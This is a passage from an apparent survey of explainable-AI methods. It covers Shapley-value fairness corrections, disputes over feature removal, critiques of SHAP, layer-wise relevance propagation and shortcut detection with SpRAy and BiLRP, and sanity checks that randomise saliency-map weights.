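Begley and colleagues also propose a meta algorithm for making an unfair model fairer. It leaves the original model f unchanged and trains a second model to correct it, whereas many existing methods train a new model with a fairness requirement built in. The corrected prediction is f + δ, where δ is the change in probability produced by the second model. The second model makes its adjustment on the log-odds scale, which keeps the corrected prediction between 0 and 1. Any existing training method for fairness can be used to train it.

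Shapley values are linear, which means that the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their values. Suppose the correction in the income example takes 0.25 off the score of every married person and adds 0.25 to that of every unmarried person:

| | Original | Correction | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for a married person with long hours | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| That person's share for marriage | 0.275 | −0.25 | 0.025 |
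| That person's share for hours | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Marriage's share of the gap between groups | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

In each row, the values for the original model and the correction add up to the value for the result, so the three explanations are always consistent. The correction has removed the gap, but among people who work shorter hours, married people now score 0.25 and unmarried people 0.35.

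Linearity also helps if a developer trains a fair model from scratch, because subtracting the original model's Shapley values from the new model's gives a consistent explanation of the difference between them. But the correction can also work on a model that the developer can only query over a network, or on a set of handwritten rules, and a small correction may avoid the need to retrain a large model.

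In the income experiment, the correction gave up some of the predictive power of sex, marital status and relationship to reduce the gap. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the unfairness from marital status and the other features. The groups had similar average predictions partly because the model used sex to compensate, which a lender might not be allowed to do. Begley and colleagues note that the correction can leave out the protected attribute if the training method doesn't need it when making predictions.

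Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to this kind of cancellation, in which a model may favour a group through one feature and disadvantage it through another, leaving outcomes equal overall. To detect this, Ferrara trains a separate classifier to guess people's groups from their Shapley values. If the classifier does better than chance, he concludes that the model treats the groups differently. The model in the corrected income example would fail this demanding test, even though it gives the same score to people with the same marital status and hours in either group. A person's Shapley values reveal whether that person is married, so the classifier would guess the group correctly 70% of the time.

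Begley and colleagues compared corrected models with models trained directly for fairness by two existing methods. The reductions method turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary classification problems. The adversarial method trains the model against a second network trained to infer the protected attribute from the model's predictions. Besides the Adult data, they used records of 5,278 people from the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute. The table gives the highest test accuracy each method reached with an unfairness of no more than 0.01.

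| Data and fairness measure | Reductions, direct | Reductions, correction | Adversarial, direct | Adversarial, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 83.29% | 83.23% | 83.15% | 82.99% |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 73.11% | 72.73% | 74.15% | 73.20% |
| Adult, equalised odds | not reached | not reached | 75.43% | 83.53% |
| COMPAS, equalised odds | 73.39% | 73.39% | 73.48% | 72.44% |

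Most of the differences are small. The correction's 8-point advantage on the Adult data arose because the direct adversarial method gave everyone the same prediction, which is perfectly fair by this measure but useless. Begley and colleagues explain that the correction starts from a model that is already accurate and tends to stay near it. But on the Adult data, the correction produced no model that met the stricter limit of 0.005.

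Begley and colleagues report no loss of performance from using corrections, but with the adversarial method on the COMPAS data, the correction was about 1 point less accurate at every level of demographic parity they tried. That difference is about ten people in a test set of about 1,050, so it may be due to chance. A much simpler method that only adjusts a finished model's outputs did just as well on demographic parity, with 83.30% accuracy on the Adult data at the 0.01 limit, but it requires each person's protected attribute when making a prediction.

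### Two ways of removing a feature

The score of zero for sex in the retrained model depends on how the explainer removes features. Begley and colleagues used marginal removal, which replaces a missing feature with values drawn from the whole population, regardless of the person's other features. Conditional removal, the alternative, draws only values that fit the remaining features. If the explainer keeps "husband" and removes sex, marginal removal will often fill in "female", while conditional removal almost never will.

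Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal. Conditional averages are hard to calculate, so they approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to marginal removal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal removal is better than conditional removal.

Their example model takes two yes-or-no inputs, returns the first and ignores the second. In the data, the two inputs always match, and 0 and 1 are equally common. For a person with two 1s, the output is 1, while the average output is 0.5. Conditional removal gives each input 0.25, because knowing either one is enough to predict the output. Marginal removal gives 0.5 to the first input and 0 to the second.

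Janzing and colleagues consider only the second answer correct, because the inputs cause the output. Typing a different value into the second field would not change the result. Correlations in the outside world don't affect this, since changing one input leaves the others alone. They worry that other researchers will try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately, and so make it worse.

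Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, including Begley and Feige, take the opposite view in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). Marginal removal, like LIME, tests a model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur. The "data manifold" is the set of combinations that the real data could contain.

To show that this causes mistakes, they generated data in which 99% of the points had 20 features that moved together. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features moved the opposite way. A model learned to pick out the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation had to give those five features the highest scores. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test even with very little noise in the data, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The error rate was far lower with conditional removal, because marginal removal had created outliers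 of its own by mixing values from different points.

Frye and colleagues also compared two models of the Adult data that agreed in 98.5% of cases, though only one depended directly on sex. Marginal removal gave sex a score of zero in the other model, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both. In another experiment, they predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, training a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of inputs. Each drug's conditional score matched the accuracy it added to these models, averaged as in Shapley's formula. Conditional scores therefore seem to measure how useful a feature's information is, rather than whether the model uses the feature.

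Suppose the data in the income example also has a column for group, which the model ignores. For a married member of group 0 who works long hours, marginal removal gives the column a share of zero. Conditional removal gives it about 0.05 and lowers marriage's share from 0.275 to about 0.22, because members of group 0 are more likely to be married.

Neither answer is wrong, but an auditor has to know which one a report contains. To find out whether a lender's program uses an applicant's sex as an input, the auditor needs marginal scores. Conditional scores are more useful for finding out whether the program's outputs vary with sex through other inputs. Begley and colleagues call conditional removal more natural, but say they used marginal removal because it is more common and makes the presentation clearer. Their finding that the retrained model had "switched" from sex to its proxies depends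 on that choice. With conditional removal, sex would probably have kept much of its score, as it did for Frye and colleagues.

### What counts as a feature

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, see no good choice between the two kinds of removal. Marginal removal relies on unrealistic inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves well on the artificial combinations the explainer tries. Conditional removal requires estimating how every set of features relates to every other, and d features form 2^d sets.

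Conditional scores also depend on how many columns the data has. Suppose the income data contains working hours twice, in identical columns, and the model's predictions stay the same. For a married person with long hours, each copy would get about 0.058, or 0.117 together, compared with 0.125 for the single column. Marriage would rise from 0.275 to 0.283. These changes are small, but someone who saw only one of the columns would think hours were less than half as important. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar problem when a sensitive feature has a perfect proxy: two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers depending on whether the auditor included the proxy.

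Kumar and colleagues also object to the way Shapley values divide joint effects. If a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For example, if one input is 10 and the other is 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. The shares are equal because neither input changes the average output until the explainer has fixed all the others. Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity rule, which makes Shapley values linear and on which Begley and colleagues rely. They accept that the rule suits models that add up separate effects, but find Shapley values of limited use for other models.

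A high score may also be a poor guide to action. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input x and output 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0. Someone with x = 1 has an output of 2, which is 2 above average, so x gets a score of 2. That person might try to raise x further, but this would lower the output, which is already at its maximum. The average output may also be an odd standard of comparison. In the income example it is 0.40, which is not the output for any of the four kinds of people.

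Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, show that scores can change even when the number of features does not. They trained a model on survey data about 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. For one person who received a negative prediction, age was the most important feature. Hwang and colleagues then sorted ages into 12 equal-width intervals and replaced each age with the median age in its interval. The model and the explainer stayed the same and the prediction was still negative, but age fell to fifth in importance.

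In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking, and it often dropped three to five places when it had ranked first. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people in a single category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. They explain the effect with a rejected loan applicant aged 30. If most applicants are older, an age of 30 is unusual and gets a high score. Recording it as "under 50" gives it a low score because that describes most people.

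Both scores may be correct, because they describe different inputs. A model that receives rounded ages responds to less detail than one that receives exact ages. The danger is that a company under investigation can choose which version to show. An auditor might not think to question grouped ages, because grouping is an ordinary step in preparing data. Hwang and colleagues found that intervals chosen to hide the effect of age generally hid it better than intervals of equal width, while barely changing the predictions.

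### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to SHAP on more basic grounds. They define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the person's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any of its features is removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a higher score.

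A model with two yes-or-no inputs is enough to produce the problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use this one:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Only the first input is relevant, because setting it to 1 guarantees this output whatever the second input is. But with all four combinations equally likely, SHAP gives the first input 0 and the second 0.25. Fixing the first input at 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if nothing else is known, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already fixed at 1, so the two effects cancel.

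Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how common such cases are by examining every function of four yes-or-no inputs with a yes-or-no output, except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.72% of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs, in at least one case. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations.

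The figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts a function if even one of its 16 cases fails. About 10% of all cases had a misranking. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 0.16% of cases, spread over 1.9% of the functions. The main example is one of these, a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature scores 0.1719 and each of the three relevant ones scores −0.1198. Real models are not a random selection of all possible functions, so misrankings could be more or less common in practice. Still, Rudin's objection applies here too, because a person who contests a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of these cases.

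In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva and his co-authors attribute the failures more specifically to SHAP's value function, not to Shapley values as such. Létoffé and colleagues describe corrected scores that use Shapley's formula with a value function derived from the logical definition. If, for instance, a coalition is worth 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 when it doesn't, the first input in their two-input model would get all the credit and the second none.

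But such a rule would discard information that SHAP keeps. In the income example, only the combination of marriage and long hours guarantees an output of 0.80, so each feature would get half the credit, even though marriage affects the prediction much more. Létoffé and colleagues can treat small changes in the output as no change, which would distinguish large effects from small ones, but someone then has to decide what counts as small.

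The dispute is partly about which question an explanation should answer. SHAP explains why an output differs from the average, and the second input in the four-row table does affect the average. Marques-Silva and his co-authors want to know what the output depends on in this case. Most people who receive a decision probably want to know this too. Someone told that the first input had a score of 0 would reasonably assume that changing it would do nothing, but it is the only input whose change would affect the result.

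### Replies from SHAP's developers

Some of the replies are improvements to the method. In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues introduced an algorithm that calculates exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, which removes the sampling error for this widely used class of models. It also addresses one complaint by Marques-Silva and Huang, who cite experiments in which SHAP's estimates had little or no correlation with the exact values. The algorithm uses marginal removal, as Janzing and colleagues recommended.

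Lundberg and colleagues also split each score into a main effect and interactions with other features. In the income example, marriage's 0.275 consists of a main effect of 0.25 and 0.025 from its interaction with hours. In the two-input model above, the first input has a main effect of 0.25 and an interaction of −0.25, so a reader can see that its score of 0 is the sum of two opposite effects. The split makes the explanation longer, because 12 features have 66 pairs.

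Lundberg and colleagues compared Shapley values with the explanations people agreed on for 12 simple scenarios and found a match in every one. An older method for trees did not always match people's explanations, and it could lower a feature's score when the model came to depend on that feature more. Agreement with people's intuitions mainly shows that an explanation is plausible, although with models this simple the intuitions are probably right.

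Lundberg and colleagues ran a more convincing test with hospital data. They used a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital for an upcoming procedure, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. A plot of how much the room feature contributed to the model's error revealed the swap, although the overall error did not. The same kind of plot exposed a previously unnoticed, temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records. Staff can check the records, so for finding such faults it hardly matters whether each score is the best possible measure of relevance.

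In a fairness audit, a high score for marital status under Begley and colleagues' method gives a developer a reason to examine how the model uses that feature. The developer can then retrain the model without the feature and measure the gap again. A low score is weaker evidence that a feature doesn't contribute to unfairness, because it may result from how the feature was removed, a duplicate column, or effects that cancel out.

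All these scores describe inputs. Begley and colleagues' income model has 50 hidden nodes, but they did not investigate what any of the nodes represents, and their method could not have shown this. The method uses only the model's outputs, so two networks that gave the same output for every input would receive identical explanations, even if their hidden nodes responded to different things.

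## How relevance is passed backwards through the nodes of a model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an explainer that uses a model's weights and activations as well as its output. It passes the output score back through the model one layer at a time, giving each node a share, until every input feature has one. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. The pixels' shares form a heatmap that highlights the areas that contributed most to the label.

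### A classifier that recognised horses by a source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that describes small patches of a picture, compares them with 256 typical patches, and adds up weighted results for the whole picture and for seven parts of it. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

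The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag naming its source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, in the test images as well as the training images, so recognising it improved a classifier's test score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show directly that the tag changed the label. Unlike the snow in the husky experiment, this flaw was accidental, and researchers had used the collection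 for almost a decade without noticing it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call such a shortcut a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network did better. The Fisher vector classifier has separate inputs for each part of the picture, which makes it easy to exploit a cue that is always in the same corner. The network had also been trained first on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs.

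### How the score is divided

When a model makes a prediction, each node contributes its activation times a weight to the nodes in the next layer. LRP goes the other way and divides a node's relevance in proportion to the contributions it received. Under the basic rule, node i gets:

R(i) = Σ (z(ij) / Σ z(hj)) × R(j)

Here z(ij) is the activation of node i times the weight of its connection to node j, and R(j) is the relevance that node j has already received. The inner sum adds the contributions of all the nodes that feed into j, and the outer sum covers every node j that i feeds into. The relevance of the output node is the output score.

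Suppose two nodes with activations of 2 and 1 feed into an output through weights of 1 and 2, respectively. Each contributes 2 to the output's score of 4, so each receives a relevance of 2. The less active node receives as much as the other because its weight is twice as large.

For the refused loan applicant, node A's share of the 0.1 score is the 0.4 it contributed, and node B's is −0.3. A's share splits into 0.8 for income, −0.6 for debt and 0.2 for residence. B's splits into 0.2, −0.6 and 0.1. In total, income gets 1.0, debt −1.2 and residence 0.3, which again add up to 0.1. The shares in every layer add up to the output score, a property Bach and colleagues call conservation.

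The basic rule breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. If a node with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 2 and −1.99, their sum is only 0.01, so the shares would be 200 and −199. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the size of the sum:

R(i) = Σ (z(ij) / (Σ z(hj) + ε × sign(Σ z(hj)))) × R(j)

With an ε of 0.1, the shares shrink to about 18.2 and −18.1, but they now add up to only 0.09, so most of the node's relevance has disappeared.

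For neural networks, Lapuschkin and colleagues mostly used the αβ-rule, which divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. The positive ones share α times the node's relevance and the negative ones share β times, where α + β = 1. The table shows the results of each rule for the refused applicant.

| Rule | Income | Debt | Residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
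| Basic | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 0.41 | −0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| αβ, α = 2 and β = −1 | 0.39 | −0.40 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| αβ, α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Three of the four rules rank debt first, but the last gives it no relevance because it excludes anything that lowers a score. Conservation can't show which rule is right, since three of the four satisfy it. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this, and define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results.

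Lapuschkin and colleagues used the last rule, in all but the lowest layer, to explain a network that played the Atari game Video Pinball. The heatmaps gave the flippers no relevance. Under this rule, a zero is weak evidence that the network ignores something, but the recorded games confirmed that the network never used the flippers. It had learned to score indefinitely by nudging the table.

A feature's share also needn't equal the effect of removing the feature. Debt has a share of −1.2 under the basic rule, but setting the applicant's debt to zero would raise her score by only 0.9, because node B would switch off before her debt reached zero.

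Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, adapted LRP to Fisher vector classifiers, which have no network of nodes. They used the epsilon rule to pass the score from the classifier's features to the image patches, then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so the heatmaps are coarser than those of a neural network. To test the heatmaps, they replaced regions of each picture with random noise, starting with the most relevant. The score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. Beating random order is a low standard, but it shows that the heatmaps contained some information about the classifier.

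### Grouping heatmaps to find unexpected strategies

A single heatmap could reveal the source tag only if someone happened to choose one of the pictures that had it. About four-fifths of the horse pictures did not. Checking every heatmap by hand is slow, and people overlook things they aren't expecting. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole category:

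1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in the category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few to the rest.
4. Check how clearly the groups separate, and have a person look at the categories that stand out.

For the Fisher vector classifier, horses stood out more than any other category. SpRAy found that the classifier used four strategies to identify them, relying on a horse and rider, hurdles and other signs of show jumping, a tag on an upright picture, or a tag on a wide one. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, because it put together scenes with similar colours and layouts.

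SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound model. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edge. This gave many aeroplane photographs plain blue bands at the top and bottom, and a small group of heatmaps highlighted these bands. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand and missed the shortcut.

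Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the finding by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most. Sky-blue strips raised the score on pictures without aeroplanes. The network still recognised aeroplanes mostly by their shape, but they warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false detections.

SpRAy reduces the number of heatmaps a person has to look at, but that person still has to work out what each group has in common. It also depends on the classifier using a shortcut for only some of the pictures. If the classifier used the same shortcut for every picture in a category, the heatmaps might form a single group and nothing would stand out.

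### A node's share and its meaning

LRP calculates a share for every node on the way to the inputs. In the loan network, B's share of −0.3 shows that B counted against the applicant, but not what B responds to. In an image network, a node with a large share might respond to fur, to grass or to something that has no name.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works on channels, which are sets of nodes that respond to the same pattern at every position in a picture. The method ranks the channels in a layer by relevance, then repeats the backward pass while blocking all but one channel, which gives a heatmap for that channel alone. For node B, the same procedure would give 0.2 for income, −0.6 for debt and 0.1 for residence.

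The heatmap shows where in a picture a channel detected a feature, but not what the feature is. To identify it, Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which the channel had the most relevance for a given label, and crop them to the relevant parts. Many researchers instead choose the pictures that activate a node most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues prefer relevance because a channel can be very active without affecting the output. For one channel and the label "dog", the 12 chosen crops all showed fur.

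The two steps can correct a misleading heatmap. When a network labelled a bird a northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap was brightest at the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. In the channel analysis, the most relevant feature was the dotted plumage, which the network had detected mainly on the body. The head stood out partly because the ordinary heatmap adds all the channels together.

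People still have to name the channels. Achtibat and colleagues say that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" reflect their own subjective understanding of the example pictures. A dozen similar crops make a name plausible, but the channel may also respond to other things in pictures that the selection left out. The selection depends on the label being explained, so the same channel can have different examples for "dog" and "cat".

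### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The horse classifier learned from labelled photographs, but many newer image models first learn from very large collections without category labels. They turn each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Developers then train small classifiers on these lists. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the representations in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. BiLRP runs LRP on both pictures for each number in the representation and multiplies the results, which gives a score to every pair of patches.

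One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP adapted to medical pictures. It correctly represented chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar, but BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on the X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues had trained a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP's representations, and it was 88.6% accurate. The X-rays came from two collections, only one of which included COVID-19 patients. In that collection, the detector gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 X-rays without COVID-19 (40%), but it gave none for the 45 test images from the other collection. The exact rate of false alarms is uncertain because 25 images is a small sample.

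CLIP also relied on text. For instance, two photographs of garbage trucks counted as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while a comparison network trained with labels lost only 0.6 points. They then removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%, and accuracy on the originals did not fall. Since removing these channels corrected the error, this is good evidence that BiLRP had identified the cause.

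Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not respond to the logos but represented fish photographs largely by the people in them. Fish classifiers built on these models lost 3.6 and 7.5 points of accuracy on pictures that all contained people. The comparison network also lost accuracy, by 2 points, so these pictures may simply be somewhat harder to classify.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture often helps it do so. Such a flaw can spread to every classifier that developers build on the model. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the researchers work, reports in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP.

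Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a simple detector that finds manufacturing defects by comparing the pixels of each product photograph with those of flawless examples. Using LRP, they found that the detector relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When they shrank the photographs with a better method, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the detector's input largely solved the problem.

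They describe their results as the first to show Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning. That may be right for models such as CLIP, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found these effects in every defect or anomaly detector it examined.

### Backward rules for language models

LRP's basic rule assumes that the weights between nodes are fixed. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, attention heads bring in information from other parts of a text, using weights they calculate anew for each text. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads by relevance, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers had rules for the attention layers but left out the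 blocks of ordinary nodes between them. *AttnLRP* (2024) introduced further rules for attention and assigns relevance to a transformer's internal nodes as well as its inputs.

Researchers still disagree about which rules are best. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared AttnLRP with an older version that treats the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP did better in tests that add or delete many words in order of relevance, while the older version's relevance scores more closely matched the effect of removing one word at a time. Both are reasonable tests of faithfulness, so the choice between the two versions depends partly on which test one prefers.

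LRP has also become easier to run. In the loan network, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each feature by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that feature. For income, this is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. Standard software computes gradients in one backward pass, so LRP needs only a few changes to that pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP to forecasting models in this way. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the individual operations in a model's calculation, so they work for any model design.

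Some researchers now use the modified backward pass without producing a heatmap at all. *RelP* uses it to estimate which components of a language model cause a given behaviour. In 2026, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* used it to improve the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a language model's activations into a ranked list of words. The Jacobian lens depends on gradients from the model's last layer, and its readings of early layers are often meaningless, possibly because errors build up on the way back. The R-lens makes three changes to the backward pass:

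- It treats the number that rescales a layer's activations as a constant.
- It treats each node's activation function as multiplication by a fixed factor.
- Where the model multiplies two quantities, it gives half of the relevance to each.

One prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated. At the word "sushi", the R-lens listed "Japan" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did so only from layer 14. Such readings could be plausible without being faithful, so the developers also ran an ablation test on 30 two-step questions. They took the direction that each lens associated with the unstated middle step, such as "Japan", and removed it from the model's activations. Removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens's on all the models they tried, except two smaller ones when the removal covered only the first half of the layers.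 The R-lens also had no advantage in finding the middle step in the smallest models.

Anthropic researchers have since used the same rules in a "J++ lens", which also discards noisy gradients (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In preliminary tests, it identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either the Jacobian lens or the R-lens.

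## Whether heatmaps depend on the model they claim to explain

The simplest heatmaps use the backward pass that computes gradients, and LRP modifies that pass. Many newer methods refine the simplest heatmaps, but some produce clear, convincing pictures that hardly change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

A gradient map is one kind of saliency map. To make one, a program runs a picture through a classifier, picks a label such as "dog" and computes the gradient of that label's score with respect to each pixel. It usually drops the signs and shows larger values as brighter pixels. For the refused loan applicant, the gradients are 2.5 for income, −2 for debt and 1.5 for residence.

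A feature can have a gradient of zero even if it made a large difference to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

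Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, which is a neutral input such as a black picture. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so x gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

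The scores always add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness, so the choice of baseline matters. The table gives the refused applicant's scores with two baselines. One is an applicant with zeros everywhere, and the other is an applicant with an income of 0.5, a debt of 0.3 and a residence of 0.5.

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Residence | Total |
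|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.48 | −0.39 | −1.10 |

Her income counts in her favour in the first row because it is better than no income, but it counts against her in the second because the other applicant earns more. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero because it matches the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores. LRP can break this rule because its scores depend on how the nodes compute the output. This is a defect when LRP is used to compare inputs, but not when it is used to study the nodes.

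Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Single-path methods add up gradients along one path from the baseline to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that proofs like this fix the type of method in advance. Shapley values, which average over many paths, can give a different answer. Suppose a model returns the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

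The tests below also involve two other methods. Grad-CAM weights each channel in the last convolutional layer of an image network by its average gradient for the label, adds the weighted channels together and keeps only the positive values, which gives a coarse heatmap. Guided Backprop computes gradients but sets negative ones to zero as they pass back through the nodes, which gives more attractive pictures.

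### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not find a good experiment for testing heatmaps. Altering pixels, for instance, produces unrealistic pictures, as it does in LIME. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by changing the network instead of the pictures. If a heatmap stays the same after what the network learned is erased, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

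One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down to the lowest. Another version randomised a single layer and left the rest intact. A second test trained a new network on pictures with shuffled labels. This network memorised over 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

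They compared the heatmaps before and after using the rank correlation of the pixels, which is 1 if both maps put them in the same order. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and compared the edges in the two maps.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
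|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Integrated gradients | Outline remained, but signs changed | Outline remained, but signs changed |
| Guided Backprop | Hardly changed | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also hardly changed when they randomised the weights. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how they measured similarity. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between the maps' absolute values reflected this similarity. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

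The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, every background pixel gets zero, so the map has the shape of the digit whatever the weights are.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran the pictures through an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. The results looked very similar to some of the heatmaps. A person who sees the outline of a bird and the label "bird" may think the network chose the label because of the outline, even if the same outline would appear for any network.

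### What the randomisation test can show

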